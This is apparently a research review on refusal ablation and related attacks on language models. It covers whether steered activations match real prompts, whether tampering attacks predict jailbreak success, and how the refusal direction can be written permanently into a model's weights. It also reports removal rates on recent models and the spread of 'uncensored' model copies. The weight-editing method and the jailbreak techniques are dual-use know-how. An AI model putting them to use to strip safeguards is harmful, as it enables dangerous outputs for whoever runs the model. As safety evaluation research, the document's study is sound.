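The first attempt to invert the steered states used SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its internal states. SipIt tries tokens at the first position until one produces the observed state, fixes that token, and moves to the next position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, this takes at most T × |V| trials, far fewer than trying every possible prompt. SipIt recovered the original prompts from their natural states, but on steered states it failed at the first token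 for every model and prompt.

That failure is weak evidence about jailbreaks. At the first position only one token can vary, so there are at most as many natural states as tokens in the vocabulary, and the steering vector has shifted the state there too. A jailbreak doesn't need to match the steered run at its first token. It could resemble that run only near the end, where the model is about to answer. SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, which excludes attacks that add text.

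When the researchers made SipIt accept the nearest token at each position, it usually reconstructed the original prompt, to which the model responded normally. Stronger steering did not bring the state closer to other tokens. Simple geometry helps explain this. Let a be the change that steering makes to a state, and δ the change that comes from altering the text. The altered text is closer to the steered state than the original is only if

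‖δ − a‖² < ‖a‖²

Expanding the left side and dividing by the length of δ gives

‖δ‖ < 2‖a‖ cos(δ, a)

A change in the text that moves the state by more than twice the length of *a* therefore increases the distance to the ablated state, whatever the direction of the move. If the move has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with *a*, it increases the distance whenever it is longer than 0.4 times the length of *a*. Replacing a word changes much of what the model encodes about a request, so the original prompt will often remain the nearest to the ablated state even if some other wording would weaken refusal.

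The same problem affects the in-context experiment, which allowed longer prompts. Mishra and colleagues put 1 to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. They measured the distance between the resulting states and the steered ones at the tokens of both the request and the answer. On Llama, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, while the attack success rate rose markedly at 32 and 64 examples. On the other two models, the distance grew only slightly.

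They infer that in-context attacks and steering work by different mechanisms. This may be true, but the distance between whole vectors is a poor test, because 64 examples also change what the model encodes about the conversation's topic, format and length. In the two-dimensional example, the plain request at (4, 3) is 3 units from the ablated state at (1, 3). A many-example prompt at (1, 9) would be 6 units from the ablated state, even though their refusal components match. A more informative experiment would measure the component along r separately and then restore it, as Yu and colleagues did for four other attacks.

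Some preliminary searches also failed. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve its results, tended to produce prompts that quoted part of the desired answer, and these prompts reproduced neither the steered answers nor the activations. Prefix tuning, which optimises a few vectors placed before the prompt, also failed to reproduce the steered answers. This is more surprising, because the vectors need not correspond to real tokens and so have more freedom than text. But the researchers tried no more than 15 vectors, and a search may fail because its optimiser is weak.

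### How far prompts and edits resemble each other

Evidence from outside the study of jailbreaks suggests that simple edits can approximate some of the ways prompts change activations. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) compared a model's activations for the same stories under different instructions, such as one about topic and one about emotion, and found that simple linear maps recovered most of the change. This suggests that steering may sometimes work because it approximates what a prompt would do, although these instructions did not have to overcome a refusal.

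The resemblance is weaker if the edit has the same strength everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations for the same response with and without an instruction in the prompt. The instruction had strong effects on some tokens and almost none on others, while standard steering adds the same vector to all of them. They imitated prompts better with an edit whose strength depends on the current state:

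h' = h + α max(0, w·h + b) z

Refusal ablation has this form. When r·h is greater than m, setting α = 1, w = r, b = −m and z = −r gives

h' = h − (r·h − m) r

which is the reset formula. Ablation therefore removes more at tokens where the refusal component is high and less where it is low, and in this respect it is closer to a prompt than a constant steering vector is. But Heyman and Vandeputte learned w, b and z from the effects of real prompts, on traits such as sycophancy. To find out how well ablation imitates a jailbreak, one could fit the same formula to successful jailbreaks and check whether the learned directions resemble r.

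Different edits can also work through the same parts of a model. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how refusal steering affects the output of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. About 10 percent of the connections between model components were enough to recover 85 percent of the effect. On Gemma and Llama, they compared steering vectors from three methods. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections they relied on overlapped by about 90 percent or more, and connections identified for one vector also worked for the others.

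This weakens the case for requiring an exact match, since quite different states can engage the same mechanism, but it does not show that prompts engage it too. Cheng and colleagues found that steering mostly changes the information that attention heads pass on and has little effect on which tokens they attend to. Freezing all attention scores reduced steering performance by only 8.83 percent. Added text, by contrast, can influence later tokens only if attention heads attend to it. Tracing the connections behind successful jailbreaks in the same way would show how much jailbreaks and steering have in common.

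### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An edit can produce an unusual internal state without changing how the model reaches its answer. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call a state divergent if it lies outside the range of states that a model naturally produces. They found that several common edits, including adding the difference between two averages, produced divergent states.

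Divergence is harmless for many purposes when it doesn't affect later computation. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and a change v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v doesn't change the result. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to whole networks with the "behavioural null-space", the set of changes that leave the output the same for every input under consideration.

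Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small example with two classes. Class A contains the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

This unit outputs zero for all four states. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first member of B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, while the network's other two units stay at zero. The network classifies the edited state as A, but only because of this unit, which no member of A activates. The same edit also switches the other member of B to A, but through a unit that class A does use. One steering vector can therefore reveal the ordinary mechanism on one input and bypass it on another.

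An edit can also have dormant effects. In an extension of the example, the edited state produces the expected answer in some contexts, but an unrelated one when the context takes a value that would not change an unedited state's answer. Testing an ablated model on a small set of prompts could miss such effects.

Refusal ablation may stop a model from refusing by putting it in an abnormal state, rather than by removing something that a prompt could also remove. Grant and colleagues stress that whether this matters depends on the claim being made. An attacker who can edit the model gets a harmful answer either way, but a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about prompts needs to know which mechanism produced the answer.

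Edited activations can stay close to a model's natural states. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied how models rate their confidence in an answer by steering activations, replacing them with averages, and exchanging or restoring them between runs. The resulting shifts were no larger than the ordinary differences between trials. By the non-surjectivity theorem, the steered states would still almost surely have no exact matching prompt, so a state that no prompt can exactly produce can still look entirely ordinary.

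### Do successful edits use hidden pathways?

The most direct test is in Liu and Chen's *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026). They planted hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters (GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5 7B), all from 2024 or earlier. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to edited internal states. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which edits had produced the expected answer only because of them. The tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

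An edited state's distance from natural states did not distinguish edits that relied on a planted pathway from edits that used the model's own mechanism. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying the planted-pathway edits, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those edits tended to be closer to the natural states than the others were. A small distance between an ablated state and the state produced by a natural prompt would therefore be weak evidence that the model treats them alike.

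Liu and Chen had more success with later layers. They forced the units there back into the range seen on natural inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their natural range.

They then applied the test to the unmodified models. At most 0.8 percent of successful standard edits depended on activity outside the natural range. The figure was at most 0.2 percent for adding a difference of averages, the edit most similar to refusal steering. These results suggest that a simple edit along a direction the model already uses does not usually work by activating units abnormally.

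Edits found by an optimiser need more suspicion. When planted pathways of the detectable kinds were present, 81 to 100 percent of one optimised method's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on them. When the researchers barred the optimiser from the main directions that normally carry the answer in unmodified Qwen2.5 7B, 49 of its 154 remaining successes on the "is" or "are" task appeared to depend on abnormal activity. Under a similar restriction on Pythia 6.9B, the optimiser had 2,232 successes across three tasks, and none appeared to depend on abnormal activity. Latent adversarial training searches for damaging perturbations, whereas refusal ablation uses a fixed direction, so latent adversarial training may be more likely to exploit pathways that no prompt activates.

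The measure behind the low figures for standard edits can miss a hidden pathway that consists of an unusual combination of units, each within its natural range. When Liu and Chen planted such pathways, the measure caught at most 2.6 percent of the successes that relied on them, compared with 80 to 94 percent for the more visible kinds. It also covers only MLP units at the last token, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention or earlier tokens. The low figures make hidden pathways a less likely explanation for ablation's success but do not rule them out, since refusal can depend on several directions and on many tokens.

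### What manifold steering changes

Researchers can also try to keep the edited state close to natural ones from the start. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, do this by fitting a smooth curve or surface, a manifold, through a model's natural states and moving along it. Ordinary linear steering moves in a straight line between two states:

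h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

Manifold steering first describes the endpoints by their positions along the curve, u₀ and u₁. It moves between those positions and uses a function S to convert the result back into a state:

h(t) = S((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

In Llama-3.1 8B, for example, the states for the days of the week form a loop. Linear steering from Monday to Thursday cuts straight across the middle, where no day lies, and the model's answer jumps between non-adjacent days. Manifold steering follows the loop and takes the answer through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model naturally produces. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 with manifold steering and 0.93 with linear steering. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, manifold steering reduced the deviation by a factor of 2.8 on average.

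A constrained edit for refusal would fit a surface through the internal states of many natural prompts, then move a harmful request's state along that surface until its refusal component was low. Suppose the first coordinate is the refusal component, and natural requests with a refusal component of 1 never have a second coordinate above 2. Ordinary ablation moves (4, 3) to (1, 3), whereas the constrained edit might stop at (1, 2). If the model still answered the harmful request from there, that would be better evidence of a weakness that prompts could exploit. It would not be proof, because the surface is continuous and prompts occupy only finitely many points near it.

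The constraint could also exclude real attacks. A surface fitted to ordinary requests may not pass near the states that GCG's nonsensical suffixes or a sudden change of language produce. These states still count as natural here because actual text produces them. A useful surface for testing refusal would have to be fitted to successful jailbreaks as well, and it could still miss kinds that no one has discovered yet.

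## Whether internal attacks predict the success of prompt attacks

Even if no prompt reproduces an ablated state, a model's resistance to ablation could predict its resistance to prompts. That would be useful because nobody can try every prompt. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to check that a model resists all adversarial text, since finding such text is a hard search over discrete choices. Attacks on activations or weights often take less compute, so developers could use them as a proxy if their results predicted those of prompt attacks.

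*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether internal attacks predict the success of prompt attacks by running 11 attacks on each of 74 models. It compared tampering attacks, which change activations or weights, with input-space attacks, which change only the text.

### The models and the attacks

Of the 74 models, 65 had gone through unlearning, which is training that tries to remove knowledge from a model rather than teach it to decline questions. The researchers made 64 of these by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and keeping eight checkpoints from each training run. The 65th was a publicly released model. The unlearning targeted knowledge of hazardous biology, measured with a multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio. The original Llama scored 70 percent on it, and guessing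 gives about 25 percent. The researchers measured an attack's success by how many percentage points it added to an unlearned model's score.

Other developers had already trained the remaining nine models, which were variants of the same Llama model. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests robustly, and the ninth was meant to comply with everything.

All five input-space attacks add a string of text to the question. Four of the attacks are GCG; AutoPrompt, which is similar to GCG; BEAST, which relies on the model's word probabilities; and a version of PAIR modified to add a suffix. The fifth is a prefix the researchers wrote by hand. They required each string to work across many questions, so that a higher score would reflect recovered knowledge rather than an answer forced by the string.

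The six tampering attacks were:

- an embedding attack, which adds an optimised vector to the model's initial code for each token of a fixed prefix
- a latent attack, which does the same to the activations at layer 5
- pruning, which removes the 15 percent of weights that matter least
- benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text
- fine-tuning on biology papers with LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone
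- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers

The latent attack took 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model, whereas GCG took at least 5,120 forward passes.

### Correlations between attacks

Unlearning can damage a model so badly that it no longer writes fluently, and attacks on such a model reveal little. Che and colleagues therefore weighted each model by an unlearning score:

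w = (drop in biology score − drop in general ability) / (original biology score − score from guessing)

A model that falls to chance on biology but keeps all its other abilities has a weight of 1. The best checkpoint from representation rerouting had a weight of 0.96. The best from TAR, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, had a weight of 0.09 because that model's general abilities had declined.

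If xᵢ and yᵢ are the gains that two attacks achieve on model i, their weighted correlation is

r = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are weighted averages. A value near 1 means that the models most vulnerable to one attack are also the most vulnerable to the other. The embedding attack, the latent attack, pruning and benign fine-tuning all tended to correlate positively with the input-space attacks. But the input-space attacks correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97.

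The researchers also looked for a simpler pattern behind all 11 attacks using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of attacks along which the models differ most. They first put the gains in a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack, subtracted each column's average, and multiplied each row by √w. Three combinations accounted for 89 percent of the variation, so three numbers per model nearly reproduce its results on all 11 attacks.

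Che and colleagues take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. They may be right, but the five input-space columns are so similar that they would reduce to one or two components regardless of the tampering results. The largest component also seems to separate the two biology fine-tuning attacks from all the others, which suggests a difference between attacks as much as a shared mechanism.

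Some of the correlation may also arise because early checkpoints have lost little of their biology knowledge, so no attack can restore much, while later checkpoints leave more to restore. This alone would make the attacks' gains rise together. Weighting by the unlearning score reduces the problem, because early checkpoints count for less, but it probably doesn't remove it. Checkpoints from one training run also resemble each other, so the 65 models provide much less evidence than 65 independent ones would. The researchers acknowledge that the models are not independent and do not use their p-values as formal tests.

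### A ceiling is different from a prediction

Fine-tuning on biology papers was usually the strongest attack. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input-space attack. The researchers then tried a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the co-authors at the institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Correlations with the private attack's success were weaker than before, but the success of pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated with it.

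An evaluator could therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. But the estimate can be far too high, as the scores of the best checkpoints from four of the methods show:

| Unlearning method | Biology score before attack | After best input-space attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
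| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |

Tampering raised scores more than prompts did in every row, but it would have misled anyone comparing RMU with representation rerouting. RMU looked safer under tampering, which added 31 points to its score and 40 to representation rerouting's, but it was more vulnerable to prompts, which added 8 points to its score and 2 to representation rerouting's.

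Fine-tuning may also be too strong an attack to reveal differences between refusal-trained models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added defences, the strongest attack on each model scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Scores this similar cannot predict which models will resist prompt attacks better. The benchmark included neither prompt attacks nor refusal ablation, so it doesn't directly test whether internal attacks predict the success of prompt attacks.

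The input-space attacks in the biology experiments may have been weaker than a determined attacker's, because each used one string for all questions, while most real jailbreakers can tailor a prompt to a single request. The result of 64 out of 65 may therefore be less reassuring than it looks.

### What tampering adds to a forecast

An evaluator who already has results from some prompt attacks needs to know whether tampering would add useful information. Che and colleagues used linear regressions to predict the success of the best input-space attack on each model from the model's results under a few other attacks. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 when all four were input-space attacks and 0.83 when tampering attacks could be included. Squared, these correlations mean that the regressions explained about 59 and 69 percent of the variation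 in success.

The test was reasonably demanding. The researchers left out all the models from one unlearning method, fitted the regression to the rest, and predicted the results for the models they had left out. They also withheld each input-space attack in turn from the predictors. This resembles the position of an evaluator facing an unfamiliar model and a new attack.

They think the improvement understates the value of tampering. The two strongest input-space attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, had a correlation of 0.88, so withholding one left the evaluator with a close substitute. A new attack might have no such substitute, but it might also differ from every tampering attack. The weaker correlations with the UK institute's attack suggest this can happen.

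The improvement appeared only for the worst case. Adding tampering results did not consistently help the researchers predict the average success of input-space attacks. The predictions also did not transfer well to the institute's own biology evaluation. Once the researchers had accounted for each model's ordinary WMDP-Bio score, most tampering results were of little use in predicting performance on that evaluation, though pruning and benign fine-tuning were again exceptions.

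### The evidence on refusal

Results for the nine refusal models are less clear. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five input-space attacks on eight of them. The exception was the model trained to comply with everything, which presumably had little resistance to remove. But Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and that of input-space attacks, and nine models are too few to establish whether one exists.

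Three principal components explained 96 percent of the variation. This is less impressive than it sounds, because nine models can differ along at most eight components once the averages are subtracted, and three of those eight is a large share.

Tampering results did correlate with Cascade, a private attack from Haize Labs that spreads its attempts over several turns of conversation. This is the study's best evidence that tampering can predict prompt attacks on refusal. But with only nine models, one or two unusual ones can produce a correlation, and this group included a model trained to do the opposite of the rest.

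The larger unlearning experiment may not show whether internal attacks predict the success of prompt attacks on refusal training. Unlearning tries to make knowledge inaccessible, so an attack has to restore access to it. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, so an attack only has to stop the model from refusing. A prompt might do that easily but hardly be able to restore unlearned knowledge.

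The tampering attacks also differed from refusal ablation. In the latent attack, an optimiser searched for a damaging vector of limited length and added it at one layer, whereas ablation involves no such search. Given Liu and Chen's results on optimised edits, ablation might predict the success of prompt attacks better than the latent attack did. It might also do worse, if prompts often defeat refusal without lowering the refusal component. Che and colleagues did not measure how well ablation predicts prompt attacks, and all their models were derived from one Llama model.

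### Why activation attacks can be far stronger

An early experiment helps explain the gap between internal attacks and prompt attacks. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) tried to make small language models produce an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens. In one version, an optimiser could change the activations of the first few input tokens, just after the model converted those tokens into vectors. In the other, a search could only replace the tokens with different ones.

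If the attacker controls the activations of *a* tokens, the longest output that the attacker can dictate about half the time is roughly

t = κa

where κ depends on the model. For Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, κ was 24, so control over one token's activations was enough to dictate about 24 tokens of output. Replacing tokens gave a κ of only 0.12. The attacker had to choose about eight input tokens to dictate one output token, which makes the activation attack about 200 times stronger per token.

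Fort explains this by counting how much the attacker controls. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 supplies

log₂(50,000) ≈ 16 bits

of information. One token's activations in Pythia-70M consist of 512 numbers of 16 bits each, which gives

512 × 16 = 8,192 bits

This predicts that the activation attack is about 500 times stronger than token replacement, while the measured figure was 200. Token replacement was more efficient per bit, needing about 8 bits of input to control one bit of output, while the activation attack needed about 22. On this account, activation attacks are stronger because they have far more bits available, and restricting users to text is itself a strong defence.

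The models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, and the optimiser's changes could be any size. Forcing a model to produce a given random text is also harder than getting it to stop refusing, and such control isn't always needed to break refusal. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later found that even random noise in the activations could break refusal for most requests on chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, counting a success at any layer. Access to activations doesn't guarantee the strongest attack, either. Hossain and colleagues found that an optimised embedding attack did comparatively little to models of this size, and fine-tuning did much more.

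The argument from dimensions applies less directly to refusal ablation. An optimiser can adjust thousands of numbers for each token, but ablation resets a single component of each state and uses the same rule for every request. It is therefore a less extreme intervention than an unrestricted search. Its strength comes from targeting the component where the model represents refusal, and a text-only attacker may still be unable to imitate it.

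### Turning vectors back into text

A researcher could try to turn an internal attack into a prompt by looking for text that produces a similar vector. The obvious method is to replace each optimised vector with the nearest real token. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that this consistently failed for an attack designed to keep a reasoning model from finishing, because the nearest tokens were too far from the optimised vectors for the attack to work.

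The choice of method also affects estimates of risk. In October 2026, Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, studied attacks that search among random vectors and convert each one into a prompt. They estimated how often the resulting prompt made a model write at least 20,000 tokens:

p = Probability[length of M(f(z)) ≥ 20,000]

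Here z is a random vector, f converts it into a prompt, and M is the model under attack. The usual f multiplies z by a random matrix and picks the nearest tokens, which mostly produces strings of rare characters. The researchers replaced this f with a diffusion language model, which turns random noise into readable English.

| Model | Usual conversion | Conversion into English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% | 0.37% |
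| GPT-5.4 | 1.31% | 0.46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.82% | 11.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.04% | 0.21% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed about 40 times less likely than GPT-5.4 to produce an overlong answer with the usual conversion, but with readable prompts their estimated probabilities were within a factor of 1.6 of each other. Across all ten models, switching to readable prompts left the estimate within a factor of two for three models, lowered it for five and raised it for two.

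These vectors are starting points for generating prompts, not activations inside the target model, and an overlong answer is different from a harmful one. The two conversions also used slightly different prompt lengths. But a test of refusal would have the same problem, because the share of internal perturbations that break a model is not the probability that a prompt will break it. To estimate that probability from the share, an evaluator has to assume which perturbations correspond to text and how likely an attacker is to find that text.

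### When an internal test would cover every prompt

Internal testing could in principle give a guarantee about prompts without predicting any particular attack. Let P be the set of all prompt-reachable states and S a set of states on which someone has established that the model behaves safely. If

P ⊆ S

then the model is safe on every prompt. S may contain any number of states that no prompt produces. The non-surjectivity theorems are therefore no objection to this argument, which only needs every prompt's state to be in S.

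The difficulty is choosing S. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses two conditions that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed for a closely related idea, in which an adversary presents "pseudo-inputs" instead of real ones. Behaving acceptably on all the pseudo-inputs must remain easy enough for the model, and if the model fails on any, the adversary must be able to find one of those failures easily. If S contained every possible vector, it would include every prompt, but Fort's results suggest that some vectors would force almost any output, so no useful model could pass. A model might pass with a smaller S, but that S might leave out real prompts.

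In practice, researchers often take S to be all the states within some distance of a known request:

S = {h(x) + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

Latent adversarial training uses a set of this kind, and related methods apply the same limit to the token embeddings. *MixAT* (2025) tested Llama-3 8B after training against such embedding perturbations. GCG's success rate fell from 47.5 to 7.5 percent, but the rate for PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, rose from 67.5 to 70 percent. For 82.5 percent of requests, at least one of the prompt attacks tested still worked. The paper attributes this to paraphrased prompts lying outside the region around the original wording. The training may also have failed to make the whole region safe, and the result can't distinguish between these causes.

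*SecPO* (2026) found that training on embedding perturbations also did poorly against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Six versions of this training left Llama-3.1 8B with attack success rates of 2.2 to 7.0 percent, compared with 1.8 percent after training on a fixed collection of attack text.

Mathematical guarantees have the same coverage problem. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a bound for small changes to the embeddings, but acknowledges that the bound does not cover some changes to how text is split into tokens. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead considered changes to the tokens themselves. They certified a safety detector built on GPT-4o against every prompt within a given number of token changes. The guarantee covered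 about two changed tokens on average, while a typical jailbreak changes many more.

### What a pass and a fail prove

Refusal ablation does not come close to covering P. A tester who applies it to 100 harmful requests checks only one edit of each. If the model refuses in an ablated state, it will also refuse in states close enough to it, but nobody knows how many prompts produce such states. In the two-dimensional example, a model might refuse at (1, 3), where ablation puts the request, and still answer the jailbreak at (1, 7).

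White-box attacks can provide bounds on robustness, but only when the attackers being compared can make the same kinds of change. Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who knows everything about a model but can still change only its prompt. If R is the share of requests on which the model stays safe, then

R(best possible prompts) ≤ R(white-box search) ≤ R(less informed search)

The first inequality is true by definition, since no search can beat the best possible prompts. We expect the second to hold because someone with more information should do at least as well, but it could fail if they use a poor search method.

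The first bound can be very loose when the search fails. On three models released in 2024 or earlier, Chen and colleagues' attack cut the measured robustness of several defences to between 0 and 2 percent. Defences that randomly alter the prompt before the model reads it seemed to be 62 to 88 percent robust. The researchers argue that their true robustness is probably much lower, because the randomness makes successful prompts harder to find but doesn't remove them.

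Ablation fits neither side of this inequality because it changes the activations and leaves the prompt alone. It can break a model that no prompt would break, so its result can be too pessimistic. It can also miss a weakness that prompts exploit. After ReFAT training, for instance, GCG produced harmful answers slightly more often than ablation did. Passing an ablation test therefore puts no upper limit on how often prompts succeed. It also shows only that one edit failed, so an attacker who has the weights might still succeed with other edits or fine-tuning.

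A fail proves more about this second attacker, because the tester has carried out an attack that anyone with the weights could repeat. A text-only attacker would still need a prompt that works, and the fail gives the developer a reason to search for one, perhaps by looking for text that lowers the refusal component while preserving the meaning of the request. Finding such a prompt would demonstrate the vulnerability. If the search finds none, there may be no prompt that can exploit the vulnerability, or the search may have been too weak.

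Ablation results could still be useful as statistical evidence of how well prompt attacks would work, which is how Che and colleagues use other tampering attacks. Showing this would require running ablation and a varied set of strong prompt attacks on dozens of refusal-trained models from several families. The models would need to differ in how they were trained, since a correlation among near-copies of one Llama model might not hold for other models.

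## Attackers who hold or can retrain the weights

Someone who has a model's weights can use refusal ablation directly as an attack, so it doesn't need to resemble a prompt to be relevant. Its importance depends on how well it works on current models, how many people use it, and whether the same attacker could achieve more by retraining the model.

### Writing the edit into the weights

Run-time ablation requires software that subtracts the refusal component from the residual stream after every layer. Arditi and colleagues showed that an attacker can get the same result by editing the weights once. Each attention or MLP step computes some vector x and ends with a matrix W, which adds Wx to the stream. The edit replaces W with

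W' = (I − rrᵀ)W

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying a vector h by I − rrᵀ gives h − r(r·h), which is the zeroing formula, so the edited matrix's output has no component along r.

To see why the two methods agree, suppose the stream h has no component along r. Ablating at run time after the next step gives

(I − rrᵀ)(h + Wx) = h + (I − rrᵀ)Wx = h + W'x

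The right-hand side is what the edited model computes with no intervention. The result again has no component along r, so the same argument covers every later step. The attacker only has to also remove that component from the tokens' starting vectors, so that the stream starts without it, and from any constants that the layers add. In the two-dimensional example, where r = (1, 0), a step that used to write (3, 2) now writes (0, 2).

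This edit has the same effect as zeroing. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that zeroing made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense. An attacker can also write the gentler reset into the weights. If the harmless average m is the same at every layer, adding m r to the edited starting vectors is enough, because no later step can change the component along r.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that the run-time and permanent versions of ablation are mathematically identical but belong to different threat models. Run-time ablation needs special software every time the model runs. Permanent ablation produces an ordinary model file that anyone can copy and run without knowing how the edit works, and *WRDO* (2026) notes that the edit adds no run-time overhead.

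The equivalence fails on some current models. Gemma and OLMo models rescale each coordinate of W's output before adding it to the stream, which can restore the deleted component. Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and the edited matrix outputs (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to r. If the model doubles the second coordinate, the stream receives (0.8, −1.2), whose component along r is 0.48 − 0.96 = −0.48. If such a model still refuses after the edit, the evaluator may not have fully removed the component along r.

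### How well the edit works on current models

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer models from four families in November 2026, using several methods to edit them. One method removes a single refusal direction, tuning the strength of the removal for each layer. A refined version first takes out the part of the direction that harmless requests share, and preserves the size of the weights. Another method removes several directions. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) adjusts each matrix so that its outputs on harmful requests resemble those on harmless ones, without using a refusal direction.

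The table shows the percentage of 972 harmful prompts that each model refused, according to an automatic judge.

| Model and release year | Unedited | One direction | Refined direction | Several directions | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | 76.8 | 47.4 | 3.9 | 42.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 89.9 | 74.3 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B (2024) | 88.3 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 65.2 | 26.6 |
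| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 89.3 | 90.1 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B (2025) | 83.2 | 33.5 | 3.6 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B (2025) | 84.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 41.7 | 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 (2024) | 55.7 | 32.8 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 (2025) | 73.6 | 28.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

On each of the four newer models, at least one method cut refusals to 14 percent or less, but the best method varied by model. Removing a single direction left Gemma 4 refusing as often as before, while ARA almost eliminated its refusals. Of these methods, removing a single direction is the most similar to the ablation that researchers use in safety tests, so those tests can underestimate what someone with the weights can do.

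Newer models were not consistently harder to edit. Olmo 3.1 resisted the direction-based methods much more than OLMo 2 did, but the two Mistral models differed little. Smaller differences in the table may be noise, since Young ran each search only once on these models. When Young repeated the searches on two smaller Qwen models, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points.

The edits usually had little effect on capability. Across these models and the two smaller ones, the average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and coding changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, except when Young corrected the refined edit for the rescaling in Gemma and OLMo. That correction reduced refusals further on all four models, by 19.9 points on Gemma 4, but it lowered the average capability score by 21.4 points on Gemma 4 and 8.1 points on OLMo 2.

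An attacker could achieve lower refusal rates than these. Young limited each method to 100 trials and a small change in the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Edited versions of Qwen3.8 and Olmo 3.1 that other people had already published refused only 1.4 percent and 0.7 percent of the prompts, respectively, with average capability within one point of the originals. But an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker. A second classifier judged only 75.1 percent of the edited models' non-refusals to be harmful.

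### How widely people share and use these models

Most people who use an edited model don't have to edit it themselves. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 3,471 original "uncensored" models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies of them, many of which can run on consumer hardware. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the copies. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of those accounts, but downstream copies of its models remain available, so removing a model from its original page does little to limit access.

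Automation has made these models more common. Heretic, a public tool released in late 2025, lets people with little technical knowledge make them. The number of new original models rose from about 89 a month in the 22 months before its release to about 338 a month afterwards, and Heretic accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026. Young also lists OBLITERATUS, another public toolkit.

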